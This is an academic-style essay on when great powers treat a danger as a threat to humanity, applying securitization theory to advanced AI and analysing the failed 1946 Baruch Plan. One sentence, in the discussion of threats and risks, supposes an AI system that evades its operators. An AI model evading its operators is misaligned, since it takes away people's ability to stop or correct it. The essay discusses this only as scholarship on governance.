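# When threats to humanity take priority over national security: the proposed conditions, applied to advanced AI

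## What it means to treat a danger as a threat to humanity

Some dangers could kill people everywhere or bring down organised society, whichever country they start in. Nuclear war is the familiar example, and some scientists now put advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in the same class. Governments can treat such a danger as a threat to everyone and accept limits on their own conduct, as the states that signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 agreed to do. Or each can treat it as a matter of national security and try to get ahead of its rivals, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with atomic weapons after 1945. Researchers have proposed several conditions that make the first response more likely: agreement among the leaders of the most powerful states, agreement among scientists, a danger that looks close, countermeasures that states can afford, stable relations between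 rivals, and a shock that forces the issue onto leaders' agendas.

The vocabulary for this subject comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of international relations scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. Their central term, securitization, refers to the process by which someone presents an issue as a threat to survival and an audience accepts that the threat justifies extraordinary measures.

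### How an issue becomes a matter of security

*Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024) gives the COVID-19 lockdowns as one example of securitization, and they contain all its parts. A speaker, such as a health minister, names the virus as a threat and says that people's lives are in danger. Those lives are the referent object, the thing the speaker says is under threat and needs protection. She then asks for extraordinary measures, meaning steps that ordinary politics would not accept, such as confining healthy people to their homes for months. The last part is the audience, which has to accept what she says for securitization to happen, for example by legislators passing the emergency law and most people staying at home. Otherwise, the minister has made only a "securitizing move".

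A disease does not automatically produce this result. Deogin points out that life carried on as normal through many past diseases, and uses a thought experiment to show that the death toll does not determine the response either. Country A builds a coal power plant near its border, and the smoke kills ten people a year in country B. Nobody expects B to bomb the plant. But if A fires a missile that kills five people in B, bombing the launch site becomes a serious option.

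Wæver took the underlying idea from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who observed that some utterances perform an action instead of describing one. A promise, for example, can succeed or fail, but it is neither true nor false. *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel, 2007) explains that Wæver treated talk of "security" in the same way, and so moved the question from whether a threat is real to what happens when somebody declares one. Leaders might accept a mistaken warning about AI or dismiss a sound one, and securitization theory describes both cases in the same terms, so anyone applying it to AI needs separate evidence on whether the danger is real.

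*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, lists three "facilitating conditions", quoted by Stritzel, that help a declaration of a threat succeed. First, the speaker has to follow the "grammar" of security by saying that survival is at stake and that action is urgent and comes before everything else. Second, the speaker's standing with the audience matters. A minister who appears with the chief medical officer is more likely to be believed than an unknown protester. Third, features of the threat itself can make the claim easier or harder to believe. For example, film of a full intensive-care ward persuades people when a projected infection curve may not.

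Stritzel finds this scheme too loose to guide research. In real cases it is often unclear which audience matters, what follows if there are several, and when an audience counts as persuaded. The model also fits poorly when the speaker is a dictator. He sees a deeper tension with Wæver's early writing, in which the words themselves create the speaker's authority. If words alone were enough, there would be little point in listing outside conditions. Stritzel favors the other reading, that a security claim draws its force from its setting, and anyone asking when a warning about AI would succeed has to accept that reading too.

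### From the state to humanity

In most securitization the referent object is a state or a nation. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, wrote that they and their colleagues had expected this because collective units such as states easily cast one another as threats, while it is hard to find an audience for claims about the security of individuals or of the whole international system.

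The second difficulty is that nobody who speaks for humanity has a parliament to pass laws or a police force to apply them, as the health minister does. Vuori notes in *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024) that national emergencies are a standard part of legal systems, whereas an international declaration of a climate emergency mostly records that a serious threat exists and does not automatically give any official new powers. A global claim also has to persuade societies that fear different things because of their different histories.

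Buzan and Wæver nonetheless thought that claims on this scale sometimes take hold, and they called them macrosecuritizations. Their four candidates were the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the war on terror. Vuori sets out their four kinds of universal claim. In the first three, speakers defend an ideology they believe would be good for all people, an ideology that gives one group superior rights, or the existing international order. Only the fourth, which concerns physical threats to humanity or the planet, has the survival of humankind as its referent object. From here on, macrosecuritization means securitization of the fourth kind.

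A national-security framing presents a danger as a threat to one state from a rival, and the remedy as strength or advantage. It can be mistaken for a humanity-level framing, in which the danger threatens everyone and the remedy is shared restraint. Deogin criticizes *Situational Awareness* (2024), in which Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States must reach superintelligence before China. The essay mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times, by Deogin's count. Deogin allows that Aschenbrenner believes an American victory would serve the whole world, but thinks that in practice this belief amounts to putting the nation first, much as it did in the Cold War. Word counts are weak evidence about an argument. The line that "the United States must win", which Deogin also quotes, is stronger evidence because it is itself a national-security framing.

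The audience for a humanity-level framing is the great powers, according to the political scientist Nathan Sears, who died in 2023 shortly after finishing a dissertation on the question. His abstract, which appears in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, starts from the absence of any world body able to speak and act for humanity's security, which leaves the great powers to settle the matter between them. A great power in this sense is a state whose refusal would defeat the countermeasure. For advanced AI, that chiefly means the United States and China. Sears's answer removes some of the vagueness that bothered Stritzel, because it narrows the audience to a few leaders and the domestic institutions they depend on. Those leaders are hard to persuade because they may command the programmes that create the danger, and each already has a rival to fear instead.

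### Words, acceptance and action

Sears called the usual result macrosecuritization failure. In his definition, which Deogin quotes, a speaker whom others have good reason to listen to on the subject warns that humanity's survival is at stake and that extraordinary steps could still save it. States then fail to produce a response "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger and ensure the security of humankind". Sears concluded from case studies of atomic energy, biological weapons and AI that this happens when the national-security framing prevails among the great powers.

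The definition of macrosecuritization failure already includes inadequate action, so the claim that failed framing causes inaction risks being true whatever happened in history. Deogin's argument that national-security framings are "definitionally" dangerous because they lead to macrosecuritization failure has this problem. Showing that they are dangerous requires evidence from cases, which are informative only if one can identify the framing without looking at the outcome.

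That is possible if one keeps apart three things that the word "success" tends to run together.

- Leaders use the words. A president or a communiqué describes the danger as a threat to humanity. Speeches are enough to establish this, and speeches are cheap.
- Leaders accept the claim. They believe that the danger threatens everyone, their own country included, and that meeting it should come before gaining on a rival. The evidence lies in private deliberations, in the instructions they give negotiators, and in what they are willing to give up elsewhere to get an agreement.
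- States act sufficiently. They take measures that meet Sears's standard and bring the danger down.

The word "prevail" is best kept for the third outcome, so that a humanity-level framing has prevailed only once states have acted sufficiently. Rhetoric and sincere alarm are not enough. Defined this way, "prevail" describes a result and cannot also explain it. The causal claim has to be that states act sufficiently when the leaders of the great powers accept that the danger threatens everyone, and fall short when those leaders put the contest with a rival first.

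Put that way, the claim could prove false. Evidence against it would be that leaders had often accepted a danger and done too little about it, or had often done enough without ever accepting it. Both patterns are plausible. Lewis Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, asks why explicit recognition of the danger of nuclear war has not led states to reorder their relations, and answers that the routines of nuclear deterrence give them a settled sense of who they are in the world. As for the second pattern, Vuori regards securitization as neither necessary nor sufficient for security. He notes that governments can take security measures without first making a public case about survival, though they may lose trust by doing so.

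Vuori's work on nuclear disarmament suggests that warning of a larger threat can be less effective. Campaigners who spoke of the suffering of individual people seem to have achieved more, through the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, than those who had warned of the end of civilisation. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, so although it was a success for the campaigners, it falls well short of sufficient action.

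The argument can become circular again if historians judge whether leaders accepted a warning by whether they acted on it, assuming that leaders who truly believed it would have done something. Evidence of what leaders believed has to predate the outcome, or at least come from a source other than it.

What counts as "sufficient" is also open to argument. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, hold that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. Deogin, who draws on Sears, counts nuclear non-proliferation and the response to nuclear winter (the prediction that smoke from burning cities would chill the planet) as at least partial successes. The two views are probably compatible, because limiting the number of nuclear-armed states reduces one part of the danger but leaves the existing arsenals in place. What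 counts as sufficient is harder to decide for AI, because experts disagree about how large the danger is.

### Success is not the same as legitimacy

Framing a danger as a security threat could do harm even if the framing prevails. Wæver himself wanted "less security, more politics", because declaring an emergency tends to close off debate. Martin (2022), in *Climate Change and Global Security*, lists harms that critics associate with security framing, including a stronger executive, secrecy and the suspension of individual rights.

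The political theorist Rita Floyd has tried to say when such harms are worth accepting. Her just securitization theory, which she summarises in Floyd, Loader and colleagues (2022), *The morality of security*, draws on the ethics of war. An actor may justly begin securitization only if there is an objective existential threat of sufficiently high probability, the referent object deserves protection, and the actor sincerely intends to protect it. The expected good must also exceed the expected harm, and securitization must be more likely to succeed than less harmful alternatives. Further criteria limit the measures and require actors to end them once the threat is neutralised. Securitization is permissible when it meets the criteria for starting, but it becomes a duty only after ordinary politics has failed.

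These conditions determine whether an emergency declaration is legitimate, and they are largely independent of the conditions for its success. Someone can win emergency powers by lying about an invented enemy, while a scientist who honestly reports a real danger can fail to persuade anyone. The two sets of conditions overlap only in Floyd's requirement that there be a reasonable chance of success. Because of that requirement, evidence that rival powers will never cooperate would also weaken the moral case for declaring an emergency on humanity's behalf.

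In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) proposed a framework for security policy in which the thing to be protected is humankind, and he thought the moral case for it was strong. The framework covers dangers that originate in human action and could cause anything from the collapse of civilisation to human extinction. Sears argued that military force and the balance of power were ways for states to protect themselves from one another, and that they offer no protection when a weapon or technology endangers all states at once. He also warned that applying the national-security frame to such dangers could make them worse, presumably because each state's effort to stay ahead adds to the threat they all face.

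Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, agree that the mismatch exists but doubt the remedy. Somebody has to decide what "humanity" needs, and they fear the result would be "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity", with a global security elite acting through the existing hierarchy of states. They also doubt that a way of speaking that developed around the sovereign state, and tends to divide the world into us and them, can be applied to the whole planet without carrying over its old practices.

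Their short essay is mostly conceptual, but Vuori's research on China provides an example. The Chinese government had long treated unrest in Xinjiang as counter-revolution and separatism. When the United States declared its war on terror in September 2001, China joined in and relabelled the unrest as terrorism. In the past decade, its campaign in the region grew to include internment camps. The parallel is imperfect because the referent object was international order, not human survival, but the case does show a government using a universal cause for local ends. Floyd's theory offers only limited protection against this. She does not require legitimate authority and relies on sincere intention and a worthy referent object to screen out self-serving claims, but rival governments cannot verify each other's sincerity. A state that suspects an appeal to humanity is a bid for advantage will reject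 it, so the worry about legitimacy is also a practical obstacle to success.

Olaf Corry also distinguishes threats from risks. A threat involves a direct causal chain leading to harm, such as a missile in flight, while a risk consists of conditions that make some future harm possible. Hobson and Corry warn that emergency powers aimed at risks can spread without limit. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which in their reading leads to surveillance of the entire planet. Warnings about loss of control over AI, where AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably stop them, mix threats and risks. A system that is evading its operators today is a threat in Corry's sense. The steady growth of capabilities that might one day produce an unstoppable system is a risk, and a government that restrains AI for that reason cannot easily say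 when the danger will be over and the restraint can end.

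## The proposed conditions and how to judge whether they hold

If states do enough only when the leaders of the great powers accept that they face a common danger, we still need to explain why leaders sometimes accept this and usually do not. The six conditions come from political scientists and economists who worked on different problems, rather than from a single theory, and only the condition about leaders is central to Sears's work.

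### Who proposed the conditions

Nathan Sears defended his dissertation at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023, *Remembering the scholarship of Nathan Sears*). In its abstract, he starts from three background factors: the stability of the distribution of power (whether the rivals' relative strength is holding steady), domestic groups' influence over the people who judge a security claim, and political leaders' own beliefs about threats. Together these factors favour either a narrative in which humanity is in danger or one in which the nation is. When leaders adopt the narrative about humanity, Sears writes, this "can open space for great power consensus". When they adopt the national one, they fear each other more than they fear the common danger, and macrosecuritization fails.

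Sears's factors only partly overlap with the six conditions. The distribution of power can be stable when relations are not. In the early 1980s, for example, Washington and Moscow were on very bad terms although neither was overtaking the other. Domestic groups are not a separate condition among the six, but they matter here because they help explain why leaders accept or reject a warning.

The argument for scientific agreement draws most on the political scientist Peter Haas, who argued in the early 1990s that governments facing an unfamiliar technical problem turn to networks of specialists who share a view of its causes. He called these networks epistemic communities. Deogin relies on the same idea and says such communities had varying success with the ozone hole, nuclear winter and climate change. The physicists who campaigned for control of atomic energy did worse. They began only after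 the wartime bomb project had ended, when they had lost much of their access, and people who wanted the bomb for national advantage outmanoeuvred them.

Olaf Corry made an early case for both imminence and affordable countermeasures. In work from 2012 that Deogin cites, he argued that climate change is hard to treat as a security emergency, partly because it has a long time horizon and no simple way out. Surveys about nuclear war also seem to support both conditions. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a forum post summarising its author's paper in the *European Journal of International Relations* ("x-risky" is short for existentially risky), cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians said that a nuclear war could well kill them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. Survey researchers in the 1980s suggested that people saw nuclear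 war as a distant worry and thought they could do nothing about it. Politicians appear to reason similarly. Uchaev and Kvartalnov write that policy makers tend to "eternalize" global threats, which seems to mean treating them as permanent features of the world.

Economists have a more exact version of the condition on cost. Scott Barrett, who studies environmental treaties, reasons that because no world authority can punish a state for breaking its word, a treaty has to enforce itself, so that each member does better by staying in and complying than by leaving or cheating. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues in effect that an AI treaty would fail this condition. He thinks a state that broke out of an agreement near the point of superintelligence could gain a decisive lead, and that the temptation to do so and the fear that others would make any such agreement unstable.

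Lewis Jones argues that the way out of permanent nuclear deterrence is for the great powers to restore relations and move towards "common security", in which rivals seek safety together. This is a proposal about what should happen, so it is weaker evidence than a record of agreements that followed better relations.

The idea that shocks matter comes from research on domestic politics. John Kingdon studied changes in American federal health and transport policy and found that a crisis or disaster could push a neglected problem onto the agenda. Thomas Birkland later examined the same effect after earthquakes, hurricanes and oil spills. Neither studied rival states. Governments don't usually suspect an enemy after a hurricane, so these findings may not apply to an AI disaster that rival governments can blame on each other.

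### Sears's ten cases

In his dissertation, Sears compared ten attempts to present a danger as a threat to humanity. He wrote full case studies of three: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onwards. The list below is based on Deogin's summary of the dissertation.

| Case | Subject of the warning | Deogin's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Control of atomic energy | Atomic weapons in national hands | Promising start, then failure |
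| Nuclear proliferation | The spread of nuclear weapons to more states | Full or partial success |
| Biological weapons | Disease as a weapon | Full or partial success |
| Ozone hole | Loss of the gas layer that blocks ultraviolet light | Full or partial success |
| Nuclear winter | Global cooling after a nuclear war | Full or partial success |
| Global warming | Rising temperatures | Not among the successes |
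| Nuclear prohibition | The existence of any nuclear arsenal | Not among the successes |
| Artificial intelligence | Advanced AI beyond human control | Not among the successes |
| Climate emergency | Warming as an immediate emergency | Not among the successes |
| Biodiversity loss | The disappearance of species and ecosystems | Not among the successes |

Deogin counts four successes but does not separate the full successes from the partial ones. Sears's abstract is compatible with this count but does not confirm it. He describes his three main studies as cases of "macrosecuritization (failure)", and the brackets allow for the possibility that the Biological Weapons Convention was a success. His abstract does not classify the other seven cases. It is safest to treat the count as one informed reader's interpretation of a long dissertation.

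The same ten cases contain anywhere from one success to five, depending on how much danger has to disappear before a response counts as sufficient. Uchaev and Kvartalnov count no response to nuclear weapons as a success, which would remove proliferation and nuclear winter from the four successes and leave two. A stricter judge might also exclude biological weapons, because the Soviet Union secretly kept making them after it signed the convention. That would leave only the ozone hole. A more generous judge could add global warming to the original four, making five. E-IR's *A Well-Intentioned Curse?* places the securitization of climate change "between partial success and ultimate failure", and Deogin elsewhere includes climate among the claims that experts pressed with some success.

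AI should probably not count as a failure. Sears finished his dissertation a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most of what leaders have said and done about advanced AI came later, so the case is still open. Counting AI as a failure would also make it circular to judge AI's prospects from the historical record, because AI's supposed failure would be part of the evidence.

### Necessary, sufficient and helpful conditions

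A condition is necessary if success never happens without it, and sufficient if success always follows whenever the condition holds. A helpful condition makes success more likely, but success can happen without it and failure can happen despite it. One clear case of success without a condition shows that it is not necessary, and one clear case of failure despite it shows that it is not sufficient.

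Shocks are the easiest condition to test. Hiroshima and Nagasaki were as severe a shock as any in the ten cases, and the attempt to control atomic energy still failed, so a shock is not sufficient. COVID-19, which is not on Sears's list, supports the same conclusion. *Progressive and regressive securitisation* describes the pandemic as a time when states became more divided although a transnational response was possible. A shock does not seem to be necessary either, so it is at most helpful. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention without a new attack to prompt them, some thirty years after Japan spread plague and other diseases among Chinese civilians during the Second World War.

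Scientific agreement is not sufficient, because broad agreement among climate scientists has not brought a response to global warming that matches the danger. Whether it is necessary depends partly on whether nuclear winter counts as a partial success, which is disputed. Scientists argued about how severe the cooling would be, so if the case was a partial success, states can respond to some degree before specialists have settled the matter. If a stricter judge counts it as a failure, it is not evidence that states can respond without scientific agreement.

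Consensus among the great powers is the most plausibly necessary condition, as none of the cases usually proposed as successes went ahead against the open opposition of Washington or Moscow. It is much harder to argue that consensus is sufficient. Even securitization theory, according to *‘Securitization’ revisited*, explains only how collective acceptance of a threat makes a particular policy possible. Leaders still have to design the policy, pay for it and check that the other side complies. Sears is similarly cautious in writing of opening space for consensus.

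Some conditions may matter only in combination. Scientific agreement on the ozone layer coincided with substitutes that industry could afford, and either one alone would probably not have been enough. Judging each condition separately with a yes or no can miss such combined effects.

A condition can also pass the test of necessity because of how the cases were chosen. All ten cases involve a credible speaker who warned of a threat to humanity, because Sears's definition of macrosecuritization failure requires one and he looked for attempts of that kind. Every success therefore had such a warning, but the list cannot show whether one is needed, because it leaves out any danger that governments may have dealt with quietly, on technical advice, without anyone having to invoke human survival.

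### How much ten cases can prove

Suppose a condition was present in eight of the ten cases and had no effect on the outcome. There are 210 ways to choose which four of the ten cases succeed, and in 70 of them the condition is present in all four successes. It would therefore look necessary one time in three by luck. If only two cases count as successes, the probability rises to 62 percent.

A rarer condition is less likely to fit by chance. If it was present in only five of the ten cases, the chance that those five would include all four successes is about 2 percent. But a researcher who tries six such conditions, each unrelated to the others, has about a 13 percent chance of finding at least one that fits perfectly. Such a fit would still be some evidence if the ten cases were separate trials, but they are not, because four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. Excluding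 AI, where the case is unfinished, they cover only five subjects.

The conditions also tend to occur together. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. In both cases, leaders agreed, tension between the two countries was easing, and each thought it could accept the terms. All three conditions were present both times, so a historian cannot separate their influence by comparing the two cases. Six conditions, each either present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and ten cases can cover at most ten of them.

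In Deogin's account of Sears, the great powers have reached consensus when they agree that a threat to all humanity exists, that it demands extraordinary measures and that it takes precedence over other concerns. The usual evidence that they agree is a treaty, but a treaty is also a large part of the response that consensus is meant to explain. Years of negotiation could even create the consensus, by persuading officials that they share a problem.

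Earlier evidence can reduce the difficulty. Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, more than two years before states signed the convention, so at least one leader was ready to give up such weapons before a treaty required it. But a president may abandon a weapon because he thinks it useless, so we would need separate evidence that Nixon acted to protect humanity.

Guo and Zhang (2026) offer a rival explanation in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, which compares how the United States, the European Union and China govern AI. They argue that geopolitical rivalry cannot by itself explain why the three sets of rules diverge while the official language converges on safety, risk and accountability. In their view, each system's institutions turn AI into a different object of regulation, and coordination fails because the three lack "a shared reference object".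 They study regulation in general, not human survival, so the evidence is indirect. But if they are right, two leaders could sincerely agree that AI is dangerous while having different dangers in mind, and a simple measure of consensus would still count them as agreeing.

Florian Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, offers another explanation, which does not depend on how anyone frames the danger. He proposes that uncertainty and unequal material capacities make it especially hard for states to cooperate over new technologies. Each state would gain from joint rules, but none can be sure what it would give up, and some have much more to give up than others. If so, Sears may have mistaken a problem common to all new technologies for the effect of a national-security narrative. If Rabitz is right, cooperation should at first be poor even between friendly states, whereas Sears's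 theory predicts that poor cooperation comes mainly from rivalry.

These weaknesses affect some inferences more than others. Even in a small sample, one well-documented failure can show that a shock or scientific agreement does not guarantee action. Claims that a condition is necessary are far less secure, because they rest on a handful of successes that not all scholars accept. The six conditions are therefore more useful for identifying obstacles in a particular case than for calculating its chance of success.

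### The scoring rule

Each condition has a test, given below, and is graded as met, partly met or not met. A condition is partly met when one great power passes the test and the other does not, or when the test has two parts and only one holds.

- **Leaders.** The leaders of both powers accept a costly step because of the danger to all. A step is costly if it gives up something useful against the rival, such as a weapon, a technical lead or the secrecy of a programme. A leader may also be thinking of the national interest, since a danger to everyone includes the leader's own country. But both leaders must have the same danger in mind.
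- **Science.** Most specialists accept both the mechanism by which the harm would occur and its seriousness. Agreement that something could go wrong is not enough if the same people differ widely on whether it would be a nuisance or a catastrophe.
- **Imminence.** Leaders expect the harm within their own planning horizon, which might be a term of office or the period of a defence plan. Evidence can come from budgets and from orders with deadlines. A scientist's forecast counts only if leaders plan around it.
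- **Cost.** Restraint by both sides leaves each better off than a race would, and cheating does not pay. The second part depends on how quickly others would detect a cheat and how much the cheat could gain before they did.
- **Relations.** Channels between the rivals survive a crisis. Officials keep answering calls, or negotiators return to the table soon afterwards. Friendship is not required.
- **Shock.** Leaders read a harmful event or near miss as a danger to everyone. If they read it mainly as an attack by a rival, or as one company's mistake, the test fails however many people the event harmed.

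The test for leaders requires a step that involves sacrifice because public statements are a poor guide. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* analyses twenty-five statements by government agencies, technical and scientific organisations and the media, and finds both national-security claims and claims that AI threatens all of humanity. Anyone can therefore find a quotation to support either reading, and a single government may use both kinds of claim in the same month. Lewis Jones likewise describes national security and the security of humanity as often intertwined.

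Each grade is given with high, medium or low confidence. High confidence requires records from inside both governments, or several independent sources that agree. A grade based on public actions with one likely explanation gets medium confidence. A grade based mostly on speeches or an outsider's inference gets low confidence. Low confidence will often be the most anyone can claim about current AI policy, because the relevant archives are closed. The rule against inferring belief from the outcome applies to every grade.

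The six grades are not added into a total because nobody knows how much weight each condition deserves. A sum would also imply that an affordable treaty could make up for a leader who does not want one. It would count some influences twice, since a shock may work by changing what leaders believe.

Each grade also needs a date, because some conditions improve as others get worse. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* applies the Collingridge dilemma to the bomb. When a technology is new and easy to stop, people disagree about its dangers, and by the time they agree, institutions and interests have formed around it and made it hard to remove. Rabitz describes a similar tension, in which cooperation becomes easier with time in principle, but society's growing dependence on the technology works against it. Scientific agreement and affordability may therefore each hold at some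 point in a technology's history, but never at the same time.

The attempt from August 1945 to December 1946 to put atomic energy under international control shows how the rule works. The evidence on what the two leaders thought comes from the same forum post, and the judgment about the arms race comes from Deogin.

| Condition | Evidence | Grade | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Harry Truman was only half persuaded; Joseph Stalin seems never to have considered international control | Not met | Medium |
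| Science | The bomb's effects were plain; people still disagreed on whether it endangered humanity's future | Partly met | Medium |
| Imminence | American estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb ran from a few years to about twenty | Partly met | Low |
| Cost | Losing an arms race looked worse to each side than the danger to humanity | Not met | Medium |
| Relations | The Soviet delegate walked out of the UN Security Council over Iran in March 1946; atomic talks still opened in June | Met | Low |
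| Shock | Stalin ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945; Truman joined Britain and Canada in proposing international control that November | Partly met | Medium |

Relations get this grade, which may look generous for the first year of the Cold War, because the test is only whether the two sides could still talk after a crisis, and they could. If the grade is right, open channels are not enough for success. A reader who thinks cooperation also needs trust would need a stricter test, and would have to apply it to Washington and Beijing today as well.

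Two conditions were absent in 1946 and three held only in part, so we can't tell from this case which mattered most. Better verification, for example, might have reduced the drawbacks of an agreement without making Stalin interested in one.

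## What counts as agreement among great-power leaders

A leader may refuse to restrain a dangerous technology because she does not see the danger, because she sees it but cares more about beating a rival, or because she doubts that the rival would hold back too. Better evidence might change her mind in the first case and inspectors might in the third, but neither would do much in the second. "Agreement among leaders" therefore needs a definition that distinguishes these cases.

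### Four levels of agreement

Two leaders can agree on as many as four things, each more demanding than the one before.

1. The danger exists. Both think that the technology could do great harm.
2. It threatens everyone. Each thinks that the harm could reach their own country whoever builds the technology. A leader who fears only the rival's version has not got this far.
3. It outranks relative advantage. Each would rather see both sides hold back than have the technology alone.
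4. Each knows that the other agrees, and is sure enough of it to act.

The condition holds only when the leaders agree on all four. It does not require them to put humanity above their own countries. This allows for Lewis Jones's argument that protecting humanity will succeed only if states come to see it as in their own national security interest.

An example shows why the fourth matters. Suppose two leaders both fear a technology. Each values joint restraint at 10 and racing alone at 6, because the winner would still own something dangerous. If both race, each gets 4. A leader who holds back while the other races gets −12. Let *p* be the probability that the other side will hold back. Holding back is worth 10*p* − 12(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Holding back is the better choice only if *p* is above 0.8. Two leaders who are each 70 percent sure that the other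 will hold back will therefore race, although both would prefer joint restraint.

A leader who is certain that the other leader fears advanced AI may still race to build it. If she thinks he doubts that her own fear is sincere, she should expect him to race in self-defence, and so she races too.

If inspectors would catch cheating early enough to raise the value of being left behind from −12 to 0, each leader needs to be only a little more than 50 percent sure that the other will not race. But suppose each leader instead values racing alone at 12, because they care more about advantage than about the danger. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other does, and reassurance would not change their choice.

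### Whose view counts

In 1945, it was simple to tell what counted as Soviet agreement. Stalin largely decided atomic policy himself and left his diplomats little freedom, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study of the early attempts to control atomic energy.

In Washington, several groups could frustrate or redirect the president. Secretary of State James Byrnes began atomic diplomacy with Moscow in late 1945 without involving powerful sceptics in Congress, who then undermined him. President Harry Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to represent the United States at the new United Nations (UN) Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Truman also gave Baruch the power to make policy.

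The security establishment exerted influence differently, by controlling what the president knew. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, though it tested one in August 1949. His confidence rested partly on a secret effort to corner the world's uranium, so few people could challenge the estimate. Zaidi and Dafoe trace Truman's belief in a long American monopoly directly to Groves.

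Scientists had the least power to commit anyone to an agreement. The physicist Niels Bohr left a meeting with Franklin Roosevelt in 1944 believing he had made a case for international control, but Roosevelt mainly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk. J. Robert Oppenheimer helped write the most detailed American plan, but Truman disliked him and kept him out of later decisions.

Agreement requires the support of the head of government and of any body that could block the commitment. An American treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so a president who agrees with Beijing but cannot win those votes has not secured American agreement. Security officials and scientists matter because they influence what the leader believes. Officials who are about to leave office are a poor guide to their government's position. Secretary of War Henry Stimson argued for an atomic agreement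 with Moscow just before he retired in September 1945, and Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that this was easier for him because he had little left to lose.

### The attempt to control atomic energy

In December 1945 Stalin agreed to the creation of the UN commission. To prepare an American position, the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, with a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. In their report of March 1946, they argued that inspection alone would fail because, in Los Alamos National Laboratory's summary, an agency that only policed other people's work would not know enough to recognise a threat. They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. It would spread those plants among countries so that no single state would be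 left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

Baruch kept the outline but changed the parts that mattered most to Moscow. He presented his plan in June 1946, and five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a very different one.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The authority owns mines and dangerous plants | The authority runs dangerous plants; private firms mine and refine | States keep their facilities and promise not to make or use bombs |
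| Checking | Ownership, plus inspection of civilian plants | The same, beginning with a survey of Soviet resources | A committee under the UN Security Council |
| American bombs | Handed over in the last stage | Given up in stages as control takes effect | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking force |
| Violations | Early warning, then a response by other states | Swift punishment, possibly atomic attack, with no veto | Each state punishes offenders under its own law; the veto stays |

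Baruch opened with "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead*, 2005). He presented the choice as one facing all of humanity, but his plan protected an American advantage. The Soviet Union would have revealed its resources first, and the United States could then have withdrawn after giving up little. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace objected that the Soviets had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that Baruch wanted both revealed before deciding whether to go ahead.

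The commission approved its report, which included Baruch's proposals, at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The historian David Holloway explains in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that the vote did not lead to the plan's adoption because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

Truman seems to have agreed that nuclear weapons were a danger, and perhaps that they threatened everyone. He was interested enough to put a proposal before the UN, but by the middle of 1946 he had decided that concessions were the wrong answer to Soviet foreign policy. He also feared an arms race less because he believed the American monopoly would last a long time. It is doubtful that he ever ranked the danger above American advantage, and he certainly did not believe that Stalin ranked it above Soviet advantage.

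Stalin saw a different danger. In *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, an American Experience interview, Holloway says that Stalin and those around him saw the bombing of Hiroshima as directed against the Soviet Union. On that view, the remedy was a Soviet bomb. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Stalin did not appear to fear the bomb's effects or an arms race, and thought he could catch up or compensate with larger conventional forces, so he may not even have agreed that the weapon threatened everyone.

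### Did the leaders disagree about the danger or about the terms?

Some of the evidence suggests that the Baruch Plan failed because the Americans and Soviets disagreed over its terms. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, Wu (1972) identifies three disputes: the form of control and inspection, the stages of transition, and sanctions, including the veto. The dispute over stages was the deepest. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Americans wanted agreement on control before they cut their arsenal, while the Soviets wanted a ban first.

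Each side had a reason to fear going first. Inspectors in the Soviet Union might have found the sites that an American attack would need to hit. The United States was rapidly shrinking its army and, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe that only the bomb could offset. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that would have given Washington enough information without seeming to Moscow like a threat to its existence. This problem alone could have prevented an agreement, even between two leaders who were wholly convinced of the danger.

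Leaders who want a deal but dislike the terms usually bargain, and there was very little bargaining in 1946. American officials considered no concessions on the overall design, according to OSTI. Baruch made the veto his main issue, although Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that it hardly mattered, because the other states could act against one that broke the treaty, and even go to war, whatever happened in the Security Council. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the American government was negotiating only for propaganda, and that Soviet motives were similar.

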